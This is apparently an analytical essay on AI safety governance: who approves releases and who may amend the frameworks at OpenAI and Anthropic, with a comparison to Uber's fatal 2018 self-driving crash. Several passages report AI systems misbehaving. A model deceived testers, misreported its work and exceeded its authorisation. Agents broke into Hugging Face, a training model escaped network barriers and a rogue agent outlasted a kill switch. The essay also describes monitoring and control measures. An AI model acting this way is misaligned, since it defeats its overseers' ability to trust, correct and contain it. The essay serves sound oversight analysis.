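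If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI cannot deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, the company must document why, and under which foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The advisory group's recommendations inform that document. The document is useful for change control because a manager who later wants to reduce monitoring can check whether the approval depended on it.

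### The Preparedness team

The advisers need someone to produce the evidence they rely on. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Other journalists repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson denied it, telling reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

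Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes the arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams each take responsibility for one subject. The two accounts differ over whether that still amounts to a team. In the original article, published before OpenAI replied, Constantin objected that no single team now had a view of all the subjects. That could matter for a risk that crosses subjects, such as a model whose hacking skills would let it escape the controls on its biology knowledge. But specialists who work next to the engineers may hear of changes sooner, and the advisory group and Jain are responsible for combining the subjects.

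The reorganisation does not break the Preparedness Framework, which assigns duties to the advisory group, leadership and the board but does not name the team that writes the reports. An executive can therefore reorganise the technical side of the review without changing the published rules. OpenAI has also been losing experienced staff. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists the recent departures of the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam.

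### A Critical model under the old rules

In the same month, OpenAI came to a part of the framework that it had never finished, the safeguards for models rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

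Early in August, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and did not yet classify the model as Critical. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

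These precautions were burdensome but milder than a halt. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had described a stricter practice of treating models as over a threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule this out. If it had done so with Astra in early August, the instruction to halt development would have applied at once. Whoever decides how and when to classify a model therefore also decides which safeguards the rules require.

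On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. The company's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. The post announcing the designation set out the safeguards required at that level and linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

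OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November. It therefore appears to have released its first Critical model before making the update it had expected to make first. OpenAI could argue that the September post specified the missing safeguards, which was the framework's condition for continuing. But the advisory group must review changes to the framework, and it is unclear whether it must also review a standard announced in a blog post.

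The April 2025 procedure therefore remains the latest published rule on who decides, and it still gives the decision to the chief executive or his designee. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company has worked since the summer. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. "May be" is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The change could be careless drafting or a preview of the new rules.

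### GPT-6.1 Astra: the tests prevail

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not do so (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had intended the model to handle harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was authorised to do, without checking back. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

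After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to block a launch. This time the evidence came from tests that compared the model with its predecessor, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off. The commercial cost was also visible, since the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

It is harder to say how much credit the procedure deserves. Jain explained the decision in public but does not have the final say under the framework. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman may have agreed, or he may have decided before receiving any recommendation. The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and two weeks before the announcement Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of AI development. Releasing a model known to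 exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a year with fewer such incidents and a close competitor. In its November post, OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it holds back when it needs "more time", so a later release remains possible.

### Robinson's criticism

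David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years, thinks the company's safety culture is broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic. He argues that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, which guarantees failures. His examples are the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation, who design systems so that no single fault or human error leads to disaster.

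The company's record in 2026 supports much of the charge. It tightened the isolation of its research systems after the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone was not enough. On 20 September, a model in training got past the network barriers through a configuration flaw, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The report also describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

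These are still serious repairs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that since August, a process that sets off a security alert stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Because stopping is the default, nobody has to find the courage to order a halt. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also acted on test results for GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used the model.

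Robinson and OpenAI disagree most deeply about "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from what goes wrong. The Preparedness Framework lists gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring, as a possible safeguard. Robinson regards this as trial and error. It worked tolerably for GPT-4o, where OpenAI could restore the old version within days. But one of the framework's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied, and a company cannot rely on learning from such harm after it happens. For those risks Robinson's argument is stronger, unless the early steps are so confined that a failure stays harmless. Confinement can also fail, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI believed to be confined.

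Robinson has seen the company from the inside, but his is one person's view. His remedy concerns expertise more than who makes the decisions. Engineers from aviation might write better recommendations, but Altman could reject those too under the present framework.

### Who approves a release at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that these policies tend to share, meaning internal and external oversight of how a company carries out its policy. It also stresses that each policy is different, and they differ considerably on the final decision. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025. The table gives the rules as they stood then, and the companies may have changed them since.

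| Company | Who prepares or reviews the evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case and a response plan | A corporate governance body, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed | A leadership team, which can also demand more tests or safeguards |
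| Microsoft | Staff who document the risks and recommend a decision | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

Google's councils share the decision among several people, which makes it harder for one executive to push a release through but also harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. Meta does not name the members of its leadership team. At Microsoft, the executives who approve a release also run the company's AI governance programme, and the case put to them must show that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. The person responsible is easiest to identify at OpenAI, but he is also responsible for the company's revenue. The other three frameworks have no equivalent to OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general, and all three leave the final decision to people inside the company.

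## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: who may rewrite the rules

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its general promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The policy allows the company to amend it, and nobody appears to have bypassed a safeguard or overruled a reviewer. The change came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over military use of Anthropic's models.

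The rewrite matters beyond Anthropic because other companies have copied the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

### Who may amend the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also elects some of Anthropic's directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. The procedure was almost the same before the rewrite, except that the company had to publish changes before they took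 effect.

The board must consult the Trust on an amendment but does not need its consent. The Trust has stronger powers elsewhere in the policy, mostly over Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic assessments of the danger its models pose.

| Decision | Who decides | Role of the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The board consults it |
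| Approving a Risk Report and the release plans based on it | The chief executive and the officer | Receives the report after approval |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk other companies already create | The board and the Trust, as well as the chief executive and the officer | Must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
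| Ordering an outside review | Anthropic | Can require one |

The Trust can therefore veto a report that excuses a risk by pointing to competitors, but not an amendment that removes this veto power. Its best protection against such an amendment is the directors it elects.

The procedure does not require specialists to assess how an amendment would affect risk, whereas OpenAI's advisers review proposed changes to their company's framework. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must join in proposing an amendment. But the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, so it is hard to tell how easily the officer could refuse a chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy, and can relax a requirement by reading an ambiguous clause leniently, without an amendment or an entry in the change log.

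### What the February rewrite changed

The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), consisted mostly of if-then rules. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, it had to apply a defined set of safeguards. The strictest set it had worked out in detail was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which guards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

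If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable as that one until the security standard was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares the two versions.

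| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors | Removed as a general promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required at the first weapons threshold | Anthropic will maintain or improve them | Kept |
| Safeguards for more capable models | ASL-4 required, with its contents largely undefined | The strictest measures are recommendations for the industry | Weakened |
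| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable | Starting point reversed |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | A public Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some models in internal use | Added |
| Safety roadmap | None | Public goals that do not bind the company | Added |
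| Outside review | Expert input and a yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The yearly check, plus a full review of some Risk Reports | Added, for rare cases |
| Telling the board and the Trust | Before a release goes ahead | Promptly after the Risk Report's approval | Weakened |

The conditions for a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic must delay such a model if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument and Anthropic falls short of their standard. If two competitors have comparable models and one of them cannot make that argument, Anthropic has no clear lead and the second condition is not met, so it has no duty to delay.

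A footnote in the old policy said Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause but promises to remain more protective than the rival. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2023 original had limited this exception to an "extreme emergency" and that the second version broadened it. In their view, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if others were lax, and since the rewrite it starts with looser ones that it will raise if others are strict or if it has a clear lead.

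The new governance section also omits some smaller requirements from version 2.2: drills for incidents such as a pause in training, yearly reapproval of the ASL-3 safeguards, and notice to the US government when a model needed more than basic protection. The regular Risk Reports partly replace the reapproval.

The rule on changing an individual safeguard is also loose. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Reports can be six months apart, and since July each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic could therefore weaken a filter just after one report's cut-off date and not tell the public for about seven months.

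The rewrite changed the obligations Anthropic has to the public when its models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard in use at the time.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic amended the new text four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, made review more independent by giving the Trust the power to require outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

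Two of the revisions affected scrutiny inside the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised feedback on each Risk Report from "separate internal reviewers", but it now promises only to solicit internal feedback. It had also promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. The July version guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic reasonably cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. But the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the unredacted report.

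The most consequential edits changed what counts as a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must commission a full outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. The definition depends on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic revised in both April and July. A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with further acceleration likely.

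Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, so at double the rate it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Suppose that yearly progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the expected rate (3 × 3 = 9), but under the July version's explicit wording the threshold is not met, because progress is no faster than before. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway acceleration, as Anthropic's is, but the people who edit this definition also decide when outsiders must see the full report.

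If a review takes place, it comes late. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, normally after the chief executive has given approval. They have 30 days to comment in public and may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information, but they cannot stop a release.

The roadmap is easier to change than the policy, because the policy names no one who must approve a new goal. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. The record so far is good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties held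 between April and September. On 6 October, almost three months early, it declared the goal met on the basis of its own assessment.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. It had expected the capability thresholds to mark clear moments at which governments and other companies would act, but its models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

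The central argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. They also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

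These reasons support different parts of the rewrite. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with a reasoned assessment, but they do not require dropping the promise to pause. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic was in doubt, it already had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It did so in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, and it describes the cost as reasonable.

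The evidence of impossibility is also narrow. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged the fifth and highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its industry recommendations corresponds to RAND's fourth level. The old policy did warn that the most capable models might need more security than that standard provides.

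As for competition, the old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a reckless rival appeared, and Anthropic conceded in February that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument for replacing the footnote is that using it would have tempted Anthropic to play down its own contribution to the risk. The rewritten policy doesn't remove that temptation, because Anthropic can still argue in a Risk Report that it adds little to a danger others have created. The new requirement that the board and the Trust approve such a report is a better safeguard against it.

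Events later in the year tested the claim about unilateral pauses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. The company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Anthropic had been publicly listed for only 11 days, and Amodei described the delays as "costly".

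Anthropic can slow down on its own for weeks, even under pressure from shareholders. This is weak evidence about whether it would pause for years, which the old rules could have required if a safeguard proved very hard to build. OpenAI had also interrupted some of its training that year, so Anthropic was not slowing down alone. Defenders of the rewrite can argue that Anthropic showed caution without a rule requiring it. But if a pause depends on the chief executive's judgement, the chief executive can also decide to end it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and the present policy relies mostly on Anthropic being willing.

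### The critics' reply

Critics object that a commitment gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it as soon as it starts to bind. The policy's history offers some support. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes, and several of them relaxed a requirement that was close to taking effect or that the company had just missed:

- In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing.
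- In May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse through the public product was the more likely danger.
- On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A model at that level would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement.

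Anthropic's reasons may all be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell an honest correction from a convenient one if the people burdened by a rule also propose the changes to it. A company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it, so even an honest company would make many of its corrections then. Anthropic was open about the timing, writing that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the dropped rule would have required, and it has sometimes tightened the policy, for example by giving the Trust new powers.

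The old policy still gave more than "little assurance." Anthropic says the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters against weapons requests. The promise worked because staff believed it, and they probably would not have made that effort if they had expected the deadline to move. Rewriting the policy makes Anthropic's next promise harder to believe. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments, and fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

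They nevertheless came to a fairly positive view. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit in the footnote, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not have followed. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their main remaining complaint is that the company still sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses its redactions. Among other remedies, they suggest minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

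Those remedies would strengthen the rules but would not make them harder to rewrite. To do that, Anthropic could add a requirement only for amendments that weaken a safeguard. It could require the Trust's consent, or a notice period of some months so that outsiders could respond before the change took effect. Anthropic could still correct a bad rule, but it could no longer weaken a safeguard both quickly and on its own.

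### What the law requires when a company changes its framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company's promises therefore have some legal force while they remain in the framework, but the company can remove one and justify the change up to a month later. Anthropic's own amendment rule is faster, but it requires a list of the differences rather than a justification.

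New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires companies to publish and justify material changes. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor may discover that a company has ignored its framework, which readers could not learn from the published text. But an auditor checking compliance would not count a deleted requirement as a failure.

None of these laws appears to let an outsider block a change to the company's framework. A regulator may still penalise the company for a missing justification or a broken promise, and bad publicity may make its board hesitate.

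It is also unclear how far these duties apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The duty to justify changes applies most clearly to that framework. If Anthropic drops a promise that appears only in the policy, it may not have to explain why to the state. It did publish its reasons for the February rewrite on the day the new text took effect.

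## Uber's self-driving test cars: protective layers removed one at a time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

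The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash and Uber's test programme. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for this section. Uber was testing unfinished software on public streets, so it had to expect mistakes and rely on other safeguards to catch them. By the night of the crash, several of those safeguards were missing or weak.

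### Four layers and the reasons for weakening them

| Layer | Protection available | On the night of the crash | Uber's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Active when a person drives the car | Off whenever Uber's system drove | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Braking as soon as the system detects an emergency | A one-second pause, then hard braking only if it could prevent the crash | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres |
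| People in the car | Two operators, one watching the road and one recording events | One operator doing both jobs | A new tablet made recording easier, and Uber could run more cars |
| Supervision of operators | Regular review of video from a camera facing the operator | Occasional checks, usually after a report of misconduct | None recorded |

Volvo's system could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake by itself at speeds of up to 43 mph. Volvo and Uber both considered it incompatible with Uber's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because no rule set which system's commands the brakes should follow. Volvo therefore let Uber design the test car so that Volvo's safety features switched off automatically. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing the frequency of its radars and working out with Volvo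 which system should take priority.

Uber's own emergency braking was weaker than the system it replaced. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. When the system detected an emergency, it held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for a way round it. The operator was supposed to take over in that second, but the car did not alert them. If a crash was still avoidable after the pause, the car braked up to its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The NTSB accepted that a pause could be reasonable in experimental software prone to false alarms, but found that the lack of hard braking in an unavoidable crash increased the risk.

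Uber cut the crew of each test car from two to one in September and October 2017. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat, recorded unusual events on a laptop and watched for odd behaviour by the car. Uber called the cut an operational decision. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The remaining operator had to watch the road but also look away from it to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching. Ian Bennett, a former Uber operator, said in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database that "it was easy to get complacent" after a long time with the system.

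Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and the cameras in its cars could have helped it enforce the ban. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. Catching that many through infrequent checks should have led Uber to check more often. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, even though Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

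Only the cut to one operator has a known date, so the order of the changes is uncertain. The braking pause may have been part of the design from the start.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected and used the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and started again. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did, even though Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

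| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
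| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer round it; the braking pause begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

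Removing the one-second pause would probably not have prevented the collision by itself. Under Uber's limits, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking (7 ÷ 5 = 1.4), and the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Earlier braking could still have made the impact less severe.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was judging its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact count should be treated with some caution. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated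 the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that a driver who started braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve would have stopped in time. It concluded that Vasquez would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and react if she had been watching the road.

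### Changes that no one assessed together

The NTSB report records no assessment of how these changes would work in combination, although each relied on another layer. The braking pause and the removal of the second operator were both tolerable if the remaining operator stayed alert, which Uber could have checked with its cameras but rarely did. Switching off Volvo's braking left no independent system to step in if both the software and the operator failed. Together, the changes meant that if the software misjudged a pedestrian, avoiding a crash depended on one person's attention.

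That was a poor layer to depend on, because people monitor automated systems badly and get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, an effect known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the term to Uber as well. He thought the company dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well.

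The NTSB attributes the decisions to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and does not name the managers who made them. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan, operational safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had the duties of a safety manager but no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for judging the risk of a smaller crew and for running the operations that the smaller crew helped to expand.

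Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. But the number of people in a car looks like a staffing question, and a team concerned with technology could easily have missed it. After the crash, an internal audit recommended that Uber formally review, approve and test changes to the operators' interface before introducing them across the fleet. The tablet that Uber used to justify removing the second operator was one such change.

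The danger was less obvious before the crash than it looks now. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian. A reviewer in the autumn of 2017 could not have pointed to a record of near-fatal failures. But the reviewer could still have asked, without predicting this crash, what would protect a pedestrian if the software made a mistake while the operator was looking away.

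A single crash also cannot show how much protection each layer provided. A second operator might have been looking at a laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road, though Vasquez would have found it harder to watch television with a colleague beside her.

### What Uber restored before it resumed testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had restored or strengthened all four layers:

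- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.
- Uber's system braked without the pause, even if it could only soften an impact, and its braking could build up four times as fast.
- Each car carried two operators.
- A camera tracked the driver's gaze, sounded a chime after several seconds of inattention and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also changed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is weaker evidence than Volvo's simulation, because Uber's engineers revised the software after learning how it had failed.

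Uber removed the pause gradually, shortening it in steps and testing the effect of each one. It reported no increase in false alarms, but that result applies to driving at 25 mph and may not hold at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had tested in Tempe. Even so, Uber was now measuring the effect of a change to a safeguard before going further.

The reorganisation addressed who could object to a change. Uber moved its operational safety and training teams from operations into a new safety department, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected this to take four to five years.

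### Where the blame fell

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency; Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that dozens of uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so it makes little sense to treat the operator as the cause and the company as only a contributor.

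Green is right that Uber gave a person a task that people do badly. But Vasquez streamed a programme, breaking a rule she had been taught, and an attentive driver would have had time to stop. Her conduct and Uber's decisions were both serious failures, and the NTSB's own evidence gives little reason to treat Uber's as so much less serious.

Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, took the criminal case because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. Clearing Uber ended the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County.

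Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and The Independent reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

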